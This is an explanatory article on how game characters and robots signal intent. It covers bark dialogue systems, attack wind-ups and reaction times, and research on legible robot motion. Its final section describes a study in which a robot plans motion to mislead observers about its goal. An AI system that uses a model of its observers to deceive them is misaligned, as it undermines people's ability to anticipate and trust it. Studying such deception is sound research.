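Within a group, the program tests the rules with the most criteria first and stops at the first match, since no later rule could score higher. For the soldier in the example, it would test the rule with five criteria, reject it, accept the one with four, and never test the rule for "Taking fire!" Valve also sorted facts and criteria alphabetically, so the program could step through both lists together and quickly reject a rule that needs a missing fact.

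The tests take little compute because nearly all of them can be written as a check that a number lies within a range. "Health is below 30" can be written this way, and so can "the map is the swamp" if each map has a number and the range contains only the swamp's. Ruskin advises against more elaborate ways of organizing the rules, which in his experience added complexity without making the search faster.

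### Repetition and the cost of variety

Repetition annoys players and reminds them that they are hearing a recording, as when a soldier says the same words in the same tone for the third time. O'Donnell thought that even the best line suffers from too much repetition, and that predictable timing can reveal a recording as much as repeated wording can. His example was a crow that always caws just after the leaves rustle and just before the frog croaks.

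The simplest way to avoid repetition is for the program to shuffle the lines like a deck of cards and play them all before shuffling again, instead of picking each one at random. With 15 lines, the player can't hear a repeat until at least the sixteenth. Valve prevented repeats by storing a fact for each line already played and adding a criterion to check it. Ruskin called this "lame" in hindsight and wished that a response could remove itself from the database after playing.

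Bungie limited how often the more memorable lines in *Halo 2* played. Waugh (2005), in *GDC 2005 Report*, describes frequency tags such as "somewhat", "rarely" and "almost_never", and a "skip fraction" that determined how often the program skipped a triggered sound. The rarest lines were jokes. For example, if a player left the game idle long enough to visit the kitchen, a sergeant might ask on their return whether they had brought him anything.

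The program can safely skip insults and jokes, but skipping a line that tells the player about a decision can mislead them. Players who have learned that a certain change always comes with a line will treat silence as evidence that nothing has changed. If a guard gives up his search and the program skips the line, a player hiding in a cupboard will reasonably conclude that the guard is still searching.

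Too much variety can be a problem for the same reason. O'Donnell disliked repetition but made an exception for sounds that must give immediate and unequivocal information, such as a low health alarm. A grenade warning has a similar purpose. Writers can record a dozen versions, but it helps if they all contain the word "grenade", preferably near the beginning.

Recording more lines is the obvious way to get variety, and it's expensive. O'Donnell told Hedgemony (2003), in *Hedge Interviews Marty O'Donnell*, that each new category of combat dialogue could mean recording and editing 450 new lines, with at least two or three takes for every usable one. That's at least 900 takes to let characters comment on one more kind of situation. Hubbard adds that actors don't like to shout because it blows out their voices, and that it took many failed attempts to get the right intensity for *F.E.A.R.*

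Bungie kept paying for more dialogue with each *Halo* game. *Halo Dialogue Statistics, from the source* (Wu, 2007) lists 8,087 dialogue files for *Halo*, 21,090 for *Halo 2* and 39,377 for *Halo 3*, including story dialogue and alien speech. Players could never hear 15 to 20 percent of these files because nothing in the games triggered them. For *Halo 3*, that would be roughly 6,000 to 8,000 files.

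Since 2023, some writers have used language models to draft variations of lines. Ubisoft announced a tool for this, Ghostwriter, in March of that year. A scriptwriter specifies a character and the kind of line needed, and the tool proposes pairs of alternatives. The writer picks one from each pair and can then edit it, and Ubisoft uses the choices to improve later suggestions. This helps with the repetitive work of writing many versions of a line such as "reloading". The lines still cost money to record, and someone still has to decide when a character should say them.

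### Late lines and overlapping speech

A bark that was correct when the program chose it can be wrong by the time the player hears it. A soldier might start to shout that the player is behind the crates just as the player runs out the other side. Short lines help, and so does checking the facts as late as possible, as Valve did with replies. Ruskin also recommends cutting long speeches into pieces, so the program can check before each piece whether it still makes sense to continue.

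Some lines can wait for a better moment. Hubbard found that players worrying about what was around the next corner didn't take in speech not directly related to the action. He cut much of the story dialogue from *F.E.A.R.* and looked for moments when players would be receptive to the rest. O'Donnell had a similar problem with Cortana, the companion who talks to the player throughout *Halo*. Turning down the other sounds while she spoke wasn't enough, and he suggested that she at least wait for a break in the action. But a grenade warning can't wait, so the program should play it at once or drop it.

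When several lines could play at once, designers have to rank them. In *A Context Aware Character Dialog*, Naughty Dog programmer Gregory (2014) presented a system for *The Last of Us* that gave sound designers a great deal of control over such decisions. FAMNIT's *Dialogue in games*, university course slides on the system, lists its priorities from highest to lowest: death, reactions to being hit, scripted story scenes, chatter, and grunts of effort. The ranking prevents a character from saying he's out of ammunition while he is reacting to being shot.

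Chatter comes fourth out of five, although it includes most of the lines that reveal what an enemy intends. This order makes sense for a single character, because his intentions no longer matter once he's dead. It would work poorly across characters, because one soldier's grunt of pain could prevent another from warning that he is about to throw a grenade.

Naughty Dog also had to decide how an interrupted line should end. Fading it out didn't work, and adding the sound of a closing throat was a possibility, but stopping the line abruptly worked best. An abrupt stop is also the easiest to program, and it resembles someone being shot mid-sentence.

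If five soldiers see the player at once, all five have the same thing to say, so priorities alone can't settle who speaks. The program needs information about the whole group to choose one speaker. *F.E.A.R.*'s squad layer had that information. Valve's system also used it for broadcast replies, which went only to the character with the best match.

Having too few voices can also cause confusion. *Halo* had six actors for its marines, so a group of eight had to include duplicate voices. If only four marines survived and two of them had the same voice, Bungie would swap one for a marine whose voice was missing. This kept the mix of voices balanced, but an attentive player might wonder why one marine had disappeared and another had appeared.

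### Lines that tell players what they already know

A soldier's shout of "Reloading!" gives the player a chance to rush him if he's behind a wall, but adds nothing if the player is watching him reload. A developer could add a criterion that the player can't see the speaker, or lower the line's priority when the player can.

It's risky to cut every line that seems obvious, though. The developers of *F.E.A.R.* knew what their soldiers were doing, and it took them some time to realize that players didn't. A player who has the soldier on the screen may be looking at his gun, the health display or someone else. It's better to start by cutting lines about facts nobody could miss, such as missing limbs, and to keep the lines that give reasons. A player can see that a soldier is staying behind a crate, but "I've got nowhere to go!" explains why he's staying there.

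### Players who can't hear the line

A spoken line doesn't help a player who can't make out the words, and distance is one cause. In the real world, the intensity of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so a guard's voice is a hundredth as intense at 20 meters as at 2 meters. Naughty Dog used an artificial curve instead for dialogue in *The Last of Us*. The volume falls slowly near the listener, faster in the middle range, and slowly again far away, which keeps distant speech easier to understand.

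Valve's *Team Fortress 2* lets players call for a medic or ask for equipment by pressing a button. Each player hears the line in their own language, so a player in Spain who doesn't speak English can understand a request from an American teammate.

Players who are deaf or hard of hearing, or who have the sound off, need to see the information that a bark carries. Captions are the usual solution, but the words alone leave out much of what a listener hears, such as the direction of a shout and perhaps whose voice it is. Naughty Dog's *The Last of Us Part II* (2020) offers captions for combat as well as for the story, and can add the speaker's name and an arrow pointing towards a speaker who is off screen.

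Captions also need to follow the same timing rules as the speech. If a soldier dies while announcing a grenade and the full caption stays on the screen, the player may prepare for a grenade that he never threw. When several characters shout at once, a player who can hear them can pick out the closest or most frightened voice, but one who relies on captions has to read several lines in the middle of a fight. The program has to choose which captions to display, and it should show warnings in place of jokes.

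For urgent events, a symbol is often quicker to read than a sentence. *Fortnite* has an option that marks sounds such as footsteps and gunfire with icons around the center of the screen, placed to show the direction they come from. A designer could show a grenade warning the same way. Lines that explain a reason, such as "I've got nowhere to go!", are much harder to turn into icons, so they will usually need words.

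## Showing intent through posture, gaze and attack warnings

A spoken warning can take longer than the attack it announces. If an ogre needs 0.6 seconds to bring his club down, a line such as "I'm going to crush you!" would still be playing when the club landed. But the player can see the club going up as soon as it moves, and can see exactly when it starts to come down. A posture can also last much longer than a line. A guard says "What was that?" once, but he can creep along with his lantern raised for as long as he is searching, so a player who looks up ten seconds late can still tell what he's doing. The direction of his head also shows what has caught his attention, without a line of dialogue.

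Bodies are much worse at explaining reasons, so speech and movement work best together. *Creating Interactive Virtual Humans* (Gratch, Rickel and colleagues, 2002) points out that in conversation, the meaning of a word affects how people interpret a gesture, and vice versa. When a soldier points at a crate and shouts "Over there!", the gesture shows the player which crate he means, and the shout makes it clear that he is giving directions.

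### Posture, gesture and gaze in *Halo*

Butcher and Griesemer explained how *Halo* used language, posture and gesture. For aliens who spoke no English, Bungie reversed recordings of English speech to get lines like "wort wort wort", which mean nothing to players but still convey a mood. A character's posture matched its intention, with different animations for sneaking, running and hiding. A gesture was a single animation, such as a dive or a roll, that the program triggered at a particular moment.

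Posture and gesture suit different kinds of information because players often look away. A player who misses a gesture has missed it for good. If an enemy's decision will matter for the next minute, his posture should show it throughout.

Bungie also used gaze. Each character had its own record of the things around it, which the program used to control separately where the character faced, aimed and looked. A marine could run towards a door while pointing his rifle down the corridor he came from and glancing at a body on the floor. In *Halo*, characters turned to look at newcomers, watched friends walk past, investigated dead bodies, and spun around to track a player who started shooting. Butcher and Griesemer thought this gave them a lot of lifelike behavior for very little extra work, since the game needed the record anyway.

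Isla and Blumberg (2002) similarly suggested in *Low level intelligence for low level character animation* that a character can direct its gaze intelligently over a scene if its program keeps track of objects that have gone out of sight. A guard with this memory could keep staring at the pillar where a thief disappeared. The player would learn that the guard had seen the thief and where he thought the thief was now.

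A guard's gaze helps players read his intent only if the game uses the same record of what he has noticed to control both his gaze and his decisions. If an animator makes guards turn their heads towards the player now and then to look livelier, players will run from guards who haven't noticed them and soon learn to ignore the guards' heads.

The *Halo* team credited Ken Perlin, a computer scientist who worked on making posture and gaze expressive. *Embodying Emotion* (Perlin, 2002) describes a layer of code that adjusts the joint angles in a character's existing animation to suit a mood, such as fear or boredom, before the game draws the character. One walk can then serve as both a nervous walk and a weary one, so animators don't have to make each separately. Perlin wanted players to feel empathy for characters, and slight adjustments can be enough for that, but players would miss most of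 them in a gunfight.

### Anticipation and silhouettes

People bend their knees before they jump and draw an arm back before they throw. Animators call this preparatory movement anticipation. Disney's animators exaggerated it so that the audience would be looking in the right place when the main action came. If a cartoon character shoots off the screen without drawing back first, the audience may think he has vanished. Two of those animators, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, later included anticipation in a list of twelve principles of animation.

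In a game, anticipation, the movement that prepares for an action, also warns the player, so it needs to last long enough for the player to dodge. Film animators don't have this constraint and can make it as short as the scene needs.

Animators also check whether a pose would still make sense if they filled it in solid black. This is especially important in games because enemies are often far away. On a screen 1,080 pixels high with a 60-degree vertical field of view, a soldier 1.8 meters tall takes up about 337 pixels at a distance of 5 meters. At 50 meters he takes up about 34 pixels, and his hand is about 2 pixels wide. The player can't see him tighten his grip or grit his teeth, but can probably see him raise an arm above his head, because that changes his outline. So if a player needs to tell a grenade from a rifle shot at that distance, the soldier should throw with his arm well away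 from his body.

### The parts of an attack

Critpoints' *frame data patterns that game designers should know* (2023) divides an attack into startup, active and recovery phases. Startup is the wind-up, before the attack can hurt anyone. During the active phase, the attack has a hitbox, an invisible region that the program checks for contact with a target. Recovery lasts from the end of the active phase until the attacker returns to an idle stance.

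Players need to recognize the recovery as well as the wind-up, because it's their chance to hit back. An ogre who has missed might stagger forward with his club stuck in the ground. If he hits, the player's character plays a stunned animation that interrupts whatever it was doing. If the stun lasts 20 frames and the ogre takes 30 frames to recover after the hit, the player can act 10 frames before he can. But players will only dare to use those frames if they can see that he's still recovering.

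Signals and Light's *What IS an enemy attack?*, written by a designer of big-budget action games, gives a longer breakdown. Before the wind-up begins, the program chooses a target, checks whether the enemy may attack, picks an attack, and often has to move the enemy into range. The program may therefore have picked an ogre's attack a second or more before the player can tell which one it is, while the player sees only the ogre running at them.

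The attacker may also keep turning towards the player throughout the attack, which can spoil a good wind-up. If the player dodges as soon as the ogre raises its club, the ogre may turn to follow and hit them anyway. The wind-up showed them when the blow would land but not where. The attack would be fairer if the ogre stopped turning shortly before the club came down.

Slow attacks suit computer-controlled enemies much better than human opponents. Critpoints' *melee attacks in pvp must be fast* (2026) compares a fight between two people using slow attacks to rock paper scissors where one player sees the other's throw before choosing. Going second is an advantage, so both players would rather wait. A computer-controlled ogre can keep attacking even though it repeatedly loses this way, which is what its designer wants.

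### How long a wind-up needs to be

Suppose a game runs at 60 frames per second and the ogre's wind-up lasts 36 frames, or 600 milliseconds (ms). If the controller, console and television together add 80 ms of lag, and a dodge takes 5 frames (83 ms) to have any effect, the player has 437 ms left to recognize the attack and choose a response.

That's enough time for a simple reaction, in which people know what signal to expect and how to respond. PlayStation Blog's *Ghost of Tsushima*, Sucker Punch's account of its 2020 samurai game, puts simple reaction time at about 300 ms. A personal blog post, *combat design in video games* (2021), uses 250 ms as a rule of thumb. By these figures, a player facing the ogre has roughly 140 to 190 ms to spare. If Sucker Punch measured its figure on an ordinary console and television, the figure already includes some lag, and the player has slightly more time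 to spare.

The blog post does a similar calculation for a game running at 30 frames per second. It allows 8 frames for the player to react and 10 for a block to take effect, so the wind-up must last at least 18 frames. That is also 600 ms, but it assumes a slower defense and includes no time for lag.

The spare time matters because players in a fight usually have to choose between responses. *Designing for Response Tasks* (Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on reaction time, including one in which people took longer on average when different signals required different responses. Designers often force this kind of choice. The Valkyries in *God of War* (2018) are optional bosses that test everything the player has learned. According to PlayStation Blog's *How Santa Monica Studio Created God of War's Greatest Challenge* (2019), they use an undodgeable attack against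 players who try to dodge everything.

Players take longer to choose a response when the enemy could do several different things. *On Reaction Times*, a guide to the fighting game *Killer Instinct*, describes an attack that takes 27 frames (450 ms) to start up and that players can avoid by jumping. From far away, this attack is almost the only thing the opponent can do, so players can easily jump every time. Up close, the opponent has several other threats, and players may fail to react to the same attack in time.

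Players' speeds also differ more when they have to choose a response than when they only have to react. Sucker Punch found in its own tests that everyone's simple reaction times were about the same. One experiment in Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather's review partly supports this. Young and middle-aged people scored similarly when there was only one signal and one response, but the young people were faster when they had to choose. A wind-up that is comfortable for a 25-year-old tester could therefore be too short for a middle-aged player.

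Now suppose the ogre has two attacks, an overhead smash that the player should dodge and a sweep that the player should block. Both start with the same 15 frames of the ogre raising his club. Assume that blocking takes effect as quickly as dodging.

| | Attack distinct from the first frame | Attack shares its first 15 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Wind-up | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Time before the player can tell the attacks apart | 0 ms | 250 ms |
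| System lag | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Time before the defense takes effect | 83 ms | 83 ms |
| Time left to recognize the attack and respond | 437 ms | 187 ms |

A player can't reliably respond in 187 ms even to a single expected signal, so most players will have to guess. To restore the 437 ms, the designer would have to lengthen both wind-ups to 51 frames. It would be simpler to make the attacks look different sooner, by having the ogre swing the club out to one side for the sweep.

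The shared frames still warn the player that an attack is coming. In another experiment in the review, a visual warning made people respond faster to signals that needed a response, but also more often to signals that didn't. Players who see the club go up may get ready in the same way, and then dodge when they should have blocked. If a dodge worked against both attacks, the shared opening would do no harm.

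These calculations also show why small changes to a wind-up can have large effects. Cutting the ogre's wind-up from 36 frames to 30 would shorten it by only a sixth, but the player would lose 100 of their 437 ms of thinking time, or nearly a quarter, because the lag and the delay before the dodge stay the same. In PlayStation Blog's *Honoring the blade*, Sucker Punch lists the speed of enemy attacks among its ways of making *Ghost of Tsushima* harder.

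### Keeping fights fast in *Ghost of Tsushima*

Sucker Punch recorded real people swinging swords for all the attacks in *Ghost of Tsushima*, but the realistic attacks were too fast for players to react to. Slowing down every enemy attack made the game too easy. The player's attacks could still be as fast as the studio liked, so repeatedly pressing the quick attack button defeated most enemies. Hideo Kojima, a famous game designer, tried this when he visited the studio.

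The studio kept the warnings but made the fights faster in two ways. It noticed that people can anticipate a blow much faster than they can react to one. If an enemy attacks several times in a row, only the first attack has to be slow, because it signals that the rest are coming. One Mongol starts with a hit slow enough to react to and follows it with four fast ones. This presumably requires the sequence to be the same each time, or similar enough for players to learn.

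Sucker Punch also let one enemy wind up while another attacks, and two or three are often mid-attack at once. The studio timed the attacks so that the player has barely enough time to deal with each blow as it lands. If three enemies each have a 600 ms wind-up and their blows land 300 ms apart, the player still gets a full warning for each one. But the player has to notice the second wind-up while dealing with the first attack, so wind-ups need to be obvious even when the player isn't looking directly at them.

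### Sounds, markers and attackers outside the view

A player who is facing the other way can't see an enemy wind up. Signals and Light describes several ways to deal with this. Some games don't let enemies attack from off screen. Others make such attacks rarer with "attack tickets". For example, a player might have five slots, and an enemy has to claim one or more of them before attacking and free them afterwards. Five enemies can attack at once if each attack takes one slot, but an attack that takes all five makes the other enemies wait. If attacks from behind take more slots, fewer of them will happen.

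Other games allow attacks from any direction and add warnings, often an arrow that points to the attacker. Signals and Light argues that an arrow is far less informative than seeing the enemy, because it doesn't show what kind of attack is coming or how far away the attacker is. The arrow can make the player turn around, but turning uses up some of the same 437 ms. Many shooters show the direction of an attack only when it hits, which is usually acceptable because a single bullet does little damage and doesn't interrupt the player.

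In *God of War*, Santa Monica Studio moved the camera close behind the hero, Kratos, and the combat team acknowledged in an interview with Treese that players can't see enemies behind them. Vince Napoli, the lead systems designer, said it was a huge help to have Kratos's son Atreus, who can call things out and draw enemies away. The studio also divided the space around Kratos into quadrants and kept each enemy in roughly the same one, so that players could remember where it was.

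*God of War* also uses arrows. According to Video Highlight's *Evolving Combat in 'God of War' for a New Perspective*, a machine-made and possibly inaccurate summary of a talk by lead combat designer Mihir Sheth, red arrows show incoming attacks and white ones show idle enemies. The distinction is sensible because a player surrounded by five identical arrows wouldn't know which way to dodge.

Sound reaches the player from every direction, and Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather cite two studies in which people responded faster to sounds than to sights. But it's hard to pick out one warning when a dozen enemies are roaring at once. Walden (2023) interviewed the sound team of *God of War Ragnarök* (2022), who built a "threat system" to solve this. It keeps the sounds of attacking enemies in focus and turns the others down, giving enemies who attack the player priority over those who attack a companion.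 This is less realistic, since an enemy wouldn't get quieter when it turned to attack someone else, but it helps the player judge who is about to hit them.

Some players can't hear these warnings, and others can't see a wind-up. Naughty Dog's *The Last of Us Part II* can play a special sound or vibrate the controller when a melee attack is coming. A glossary lets players listen to each sound and learn what it means. Players can also turn on more frequent dodge prompts, or indicators that point towards the most threatening enemies during combat. These options repeat the same warning in different forms, so a player who misses one can use another.

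A marker can also show the exact moment to respond. Many games have the player press a button when a moving indicator enters a target zone. Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather compared four common designs with 25 participants and found that people were less accurate with a ring that grows or shrinks than with a vertical, horizontal or circular meter. The participants had nothing else to do, so the experiment can't show how well these designs would work in a fight, but it does suggest that designers should be careful about using a shrinking ring to time a parry.

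### *Halo*'s recognition pause

In early versions of *Halo*, enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognizing them as an enemy. Bungie added the pause so that a player who walked around a corner into a group of Elites could shoot first or back away. But playtesters assumed the pause was a bug, and they all said it made the enemies look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character.

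Players understandably thought so, because an armed alien looked straight at them and did nothing. They couldn't tell whether it was still working out what it had seen or its code had failed.

A realistic delay can look wrong. Sucker Punch tried giving enemies in *Ghost of Tsushima* more human reaction times, and it "looked totally wrong". The studio suspected that people get their ideas about sword fights from movies, in which the actors know the choreography in advance.

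The pause reportedly came back in *Halo 3* for snipers among the Jackals, a fragile alien species. Gfinity Esports' *The Silent Killer* describes how these snipers infuriated *Halo 2* players by killing them almost instantly. Wu (2007), in *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, wrote that Bungie had restored the pause and that this made the snipers much more fun to fight than in *Halo 2*. Wu was writing on a fan site and didn't cite anyone at Bungie, so this is weaker evidence than the studio's own account of removing the pause.

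If Wu is right, there are a few plausible reasons why the same delay worked for snipers. Players expect a sniper to take time to aim, and he is usually too far away for them to notice him staring blankly. A delay also helps them much more when a single shot can kill them.

A designer who wants to delay an enemy should therefore show players the reason for the delay. A guard who spots a burglar in a dark hallway could lean forward, squint, lift his lantern and take a step before reaching for his sword. The program might wait exactly as long as it did in early *Halo*, but the player would see a guard trying to make out a shape in the dark. The guard should start moving as soon as he sees the burglar, because players can't use the delay if they can't tell it has begun.

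### Responsive controls and readable animation

Readable animations take time, and players hate waiting for their own character. If they press the attack button and their character spends 36 frames drawing back a sword, the game feels sluggish. The long wind-up doesn't give them any information either, since they already know they chose to attack.

Developers often settle this conflict by treating the player and the enemies differently. Sucker Punch worked hard to make its hero move fluidly, but chose responsiveness over physical accuracy when it couldn't have both. Some of his attacks are quick, and the player can cancel the slower, more powerful ones at any point, for example on hearing a charging Mongol shout. The shout would be much less useful if the player had to wait for the swing to finish.

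It's harder to decide whether enemies should be able to cancel their attacks, but for a heavy attack it's usually better to finish the swing. Suppose the player runs behind the ogre halfway through his wind-up. The ogre would look more alert if he stopped and turned around, but the player would learn that a raised club may not mean anything. Smashing the empty ground makes him look a little stupid, but the player learns to trust the warning. A reasonable compromise is to let him cancel only in the first 15 frames or so (250 ms), because with the lag added, few players would have started to dodge by then.

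## Moving so that an observer can infer the goal

Game animators judge by eye whether a movement shows what a character is about to do, while roboticists have tried to calculate it. A person clearing a table alongside a robot needs to know early which object the robot is reaching for, so they can pick up a different one.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of motion that people tend to assume go together. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. Suppose a robot is about to grasp the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together. Reaching straight for it is predictable, but at first the hand could equally be heading for either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right, an observer can tell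 sooner which bottle it will grasp, though someone who already knew the goal might wonder why it took a detour.

Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting in a longer account of the work, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014). People try to write legibly for others but use their everyday scrawl in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl, even if they couldn't read it.

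Predictability and legibility conflict only when the situation is ambiguous. If there's one bottle on the table, reaching straight for it is both predictable and legible.

### The observer model and the legibility score

To choose a legible path, the robot's program has to estimate what an observer would conclude from each path it could take. Dragan and her colleagues assumed that observers expect efficient movement, and that they ask which goal the movement so far would suit best. The program measures inefficiency as a cost, such as the length of the path. It then works out the probability of each goal G after seeing part of a path:

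P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to G)) / exp(−(cheapest cost from the start to G))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and exp(−x) shrinks quickly as x grows. The symbol ∝ means that the program scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. In effect, the formula compares the most efficient route through the robot's current position with the most efficient route from the start. The difference is the detour, and the bigger the detour a goal would imply, the less likely that goal is.

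The formula is an approximation. A fuller calculation would consider every path the robot could take to each goal, treat less efficient paths as exponentially less likely, and work out what share of them begin the way this one did. That's hard to compute, so the formula uses only the most efficient path.

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments:

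legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

One possible weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The first moment then counts twice as much as the halfway point, and the last doesn't count at all. Predictability has a simpler score, exp(−total cost), so the path with the lowest total cost is the most predictable.

Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) and is heading for B at (3,4), but an observer thinks it equally likely to be heading for A at (−3,4). Both are 5 units away, and the cost function is path length. The table compares going straight to B with moving one unit sideways first. The scores use a constant speed and the weight T − t.

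| | Straight to B | Sideways first |
|---|---|---|
| Position after one unit | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Detour if the goal is A | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| Detour if the goal is B | 0 | 0.47 |
| P(B) after one unit | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Length of the whole route | 5 | 5.47 |
| Legibility score | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Moving sideways is an inefficient way to get to B, but it's a much worse way to get to A, so it gives an observer more reason to think the robot is going to B. It also makes the robot's path about 9 percent longer.

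The program finds a legible path by starting with the most predictable one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the score. The resulting path bends away from the other goal. An animator would exaggerate the movement in much the same way, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate.

This doesn't help with every goal. If a third object stands between the other two, the most legible path to it is straight, because bending to either side would suggest one of its neighbors. Obstacles can also cause problems. In an example from Dragan and Srinivasa, the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side is farther from the other goal.

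### Why too much exaggeration backfires

According to the formula, if the robot in the example went 10 units sideways, the observer should be 99.6 percent sure it was heading for B. But B is only 3 units to the right, so the robot would have gone far past it, and the whole route would be about 18 units long. Anyone watching would probably think the robot was broken or going somewhere else.

The formula doesn't capture this because the effort spent so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the program scales the probabilities to add up to one. The model only compares how well A and B explain the robot's motion, and it has no way to represent that neither does, however much effort the robot wastes.

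Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and a cost function based on squared speed, the program can always find a slightly more exaggerated path that scores higher. They therefore set a limit on the total cost, called a trust region. In the example, a limit of 5.5 units would let the robot go one unit sideways but not two, since the two-unit detour makes the route about 6.12 units long.

The right limit on exaggeration depends on how people respond. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggerated paths that stayed inside the trust region helped observers infer the goal. Outside it, the motion confused observers and made them much less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

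### What observers understood in three experiments

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's experiment used videos of a simulated point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. For each character, the researchers made one path with a higher predictability score and another with a higher legibility score. They cropped out the human's head so that gaze couldn't reveal the goal.

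The study had 432 online participants. Some were told the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. They rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on average than the legible ones. The other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored 0, and correct answers scored more the earlier they came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

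These results support the theory, but the choice of path explained only about 2 percent of the variation in either measure. HERB's two paths had legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63, so a large effect would have been surprising.

HERB was also an exception, because people did not find its predictable path any more predictable. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The result for the human character is uncertain, because Dragan and Srinivasa count it as a success but print a p-value of 0.28, which wouldn't normally be significant and may be a misprint.

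*Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) had already tested whether animators' techniques make robots easier to read. The concern was robots that stand still while calculating a movement and then suddenly move. Even robotics researchers had mistaken such robots for idle ones and narrowly avoided being hit by a robot arm.

Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made clips of a robot opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering someone into a room, and asking for help to plug itself in. In some versions the robot showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head. In some it also reacted to the result, rolling away briskly after a success or slumping off slowly after a failure.

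Online, 273 people watched clips of the robot and described what they thought it was trying to do. The robot showed forethought in all of a person's clips or in none of them, and the same was true of reactions. Each person saw the robot succeed twice and fail twice. Forethought raised people's average confidence in their descriptions from 5.20 to 5.69 out of 7, but it had no significant effect on whether the descriptions were correct.

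That would be bad for somebody standing next to a real robot, who might be surer of where the arm was going without being right more often. But the measure of correctness was crude. A description counted as correct if it contained one of two verbs for each task, such as "direct" or "greet" for ushering, so someone who wrote "showing her in" would have been marked wrong. Only 29 percent of the descriptions of ushering counted as correct, compared with 84 percent for opening the door, where the door was a strong hint. Forethought might help more in a scene where the surroundings reveal less.

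People rated the robot as more competent and intelligent when it reacted (4.72 on average) than when it didn't (3.86). Succeeding at the task raised the rating about as much, from 3.86 to 4.74. Robot designers can therefore make a robot look smarter without making it better at its job, as game developers can with their characters.

A more recent experiment found a much larger effect on what people understood. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The person steers with a joystick while the program infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If the program moves the arm straight towards the object, the person may not be able to tell whether it has inferred the right one, so they keep steering.

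Liu and colleagues made the help legible by having the program choose each small movement partly by how clearly it indicated the inferred object rather than the most similar alternative. They tested this in a simulation with 20 people and two objects that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each attempt, the simulation paused and participants said which object they thought the program had inferred. With ordinary help, they were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. This rose to 96 percent with medium legibility and 99 percent with high legibility, but some participants found the high setting too assertive and preferred the medium one.

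In a second test, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimeters apart. With legible help, they put 27 percent less effort into steering, although the task took 12 percent longer, or about a second. The delay was worthwhile because people could let go of the joystick once they saw that the arm was heading for the box they wanted.

The benefit would probably be smaller with objects farther apart, because the objects in these tests were so close together that ordinary movement revealed almost nothing about the goal. Liu and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the program is confident but wrong. They note that legible, assertive help could then make the wrong inference more obvious and harder for the person to ignore.

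### The right list of goals

For the formula to work, the program and the observer need the same list of possible goals, and the list has to distinguish between things the observer cares about. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this by having 45 people walk back and forth in a hallway 2 meters wide while a robot came towards them. In one version, the robot's motion was meant to show which end of the hallway it was heading for. The straight path was both the most predictable and the most legible way to do this, but it didn't help people trying to get past the robot.

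The researchers measured how early the person and the robot settled on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 meters apart. When the robot signaled its destination, they settled 0.08 seconds before their closest approach, no better than the 0.28 seconds without any signaling. When it signaled a randomly chosen passing side, they settled 1.22 seconds before. They settled earliest, at 1.63 seconds, when the robot adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer.

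This comparison came from an analysis that the researchers added after the experiment. The robot also did more of the avoiding when it signaled a side, so part of the benefit may have come from the robot getting out of the way. People's ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going didn't differ significantly between versions. Still, the difference in timing is large, and it makes sense because a pedestrian needs to know which side to walk on.

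### What the observer expects and can see

The observer's idea of efficient movement also has to match the definition the program uses. The five people who imagined five different paths for HERB show how hard that can be. If an observer expects the robot to swing out to the right anyway, perhaps because its hand is large, they can infer little about its goal from the swing.

Legibility also depends on how much attention the observer is paying. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs by a number that is higher for more distracted people. If that number is 2, the observer in the earlier example is 64 percent sure of B after the robot moves sideways, instead of 77 percent. Legible movement can still help distracted people. In a second study, 45 other people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. With the best version,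 they settled on a safe course 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds without signaling.

Even an attentive observer may have a poor view. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa) points out that earlier methods assumed the observer could see everything the robot did. Someone watching from the side could easily miss a hand swinging towards them, because from that angle it would hardly seem to change position.

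The same reasoning can apply to the order of actions in a plan. Suppose a robot cook could be making bread or soup. Both need salt, but only bread needs flour, so fetching the flour first reveals the goal sooner and may require no extra work. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier research on choosing actions this way, called transparent planning, which is useful when the actor cannot tell observers its goal directly.

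### Using the same model to mislead

All of this assumes that the robot's programmer wants the observer to infer the right goal. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) used the same observer model but reversed the objective, so the program looked for a path that kept the probability of the true goal as low as possible. If the robot in the example is heading for B but first moves one unit to the left, the observer will be 77 percent sure that it is going to A. The detour lengthens the robot's route from 5 units to about 6.66.

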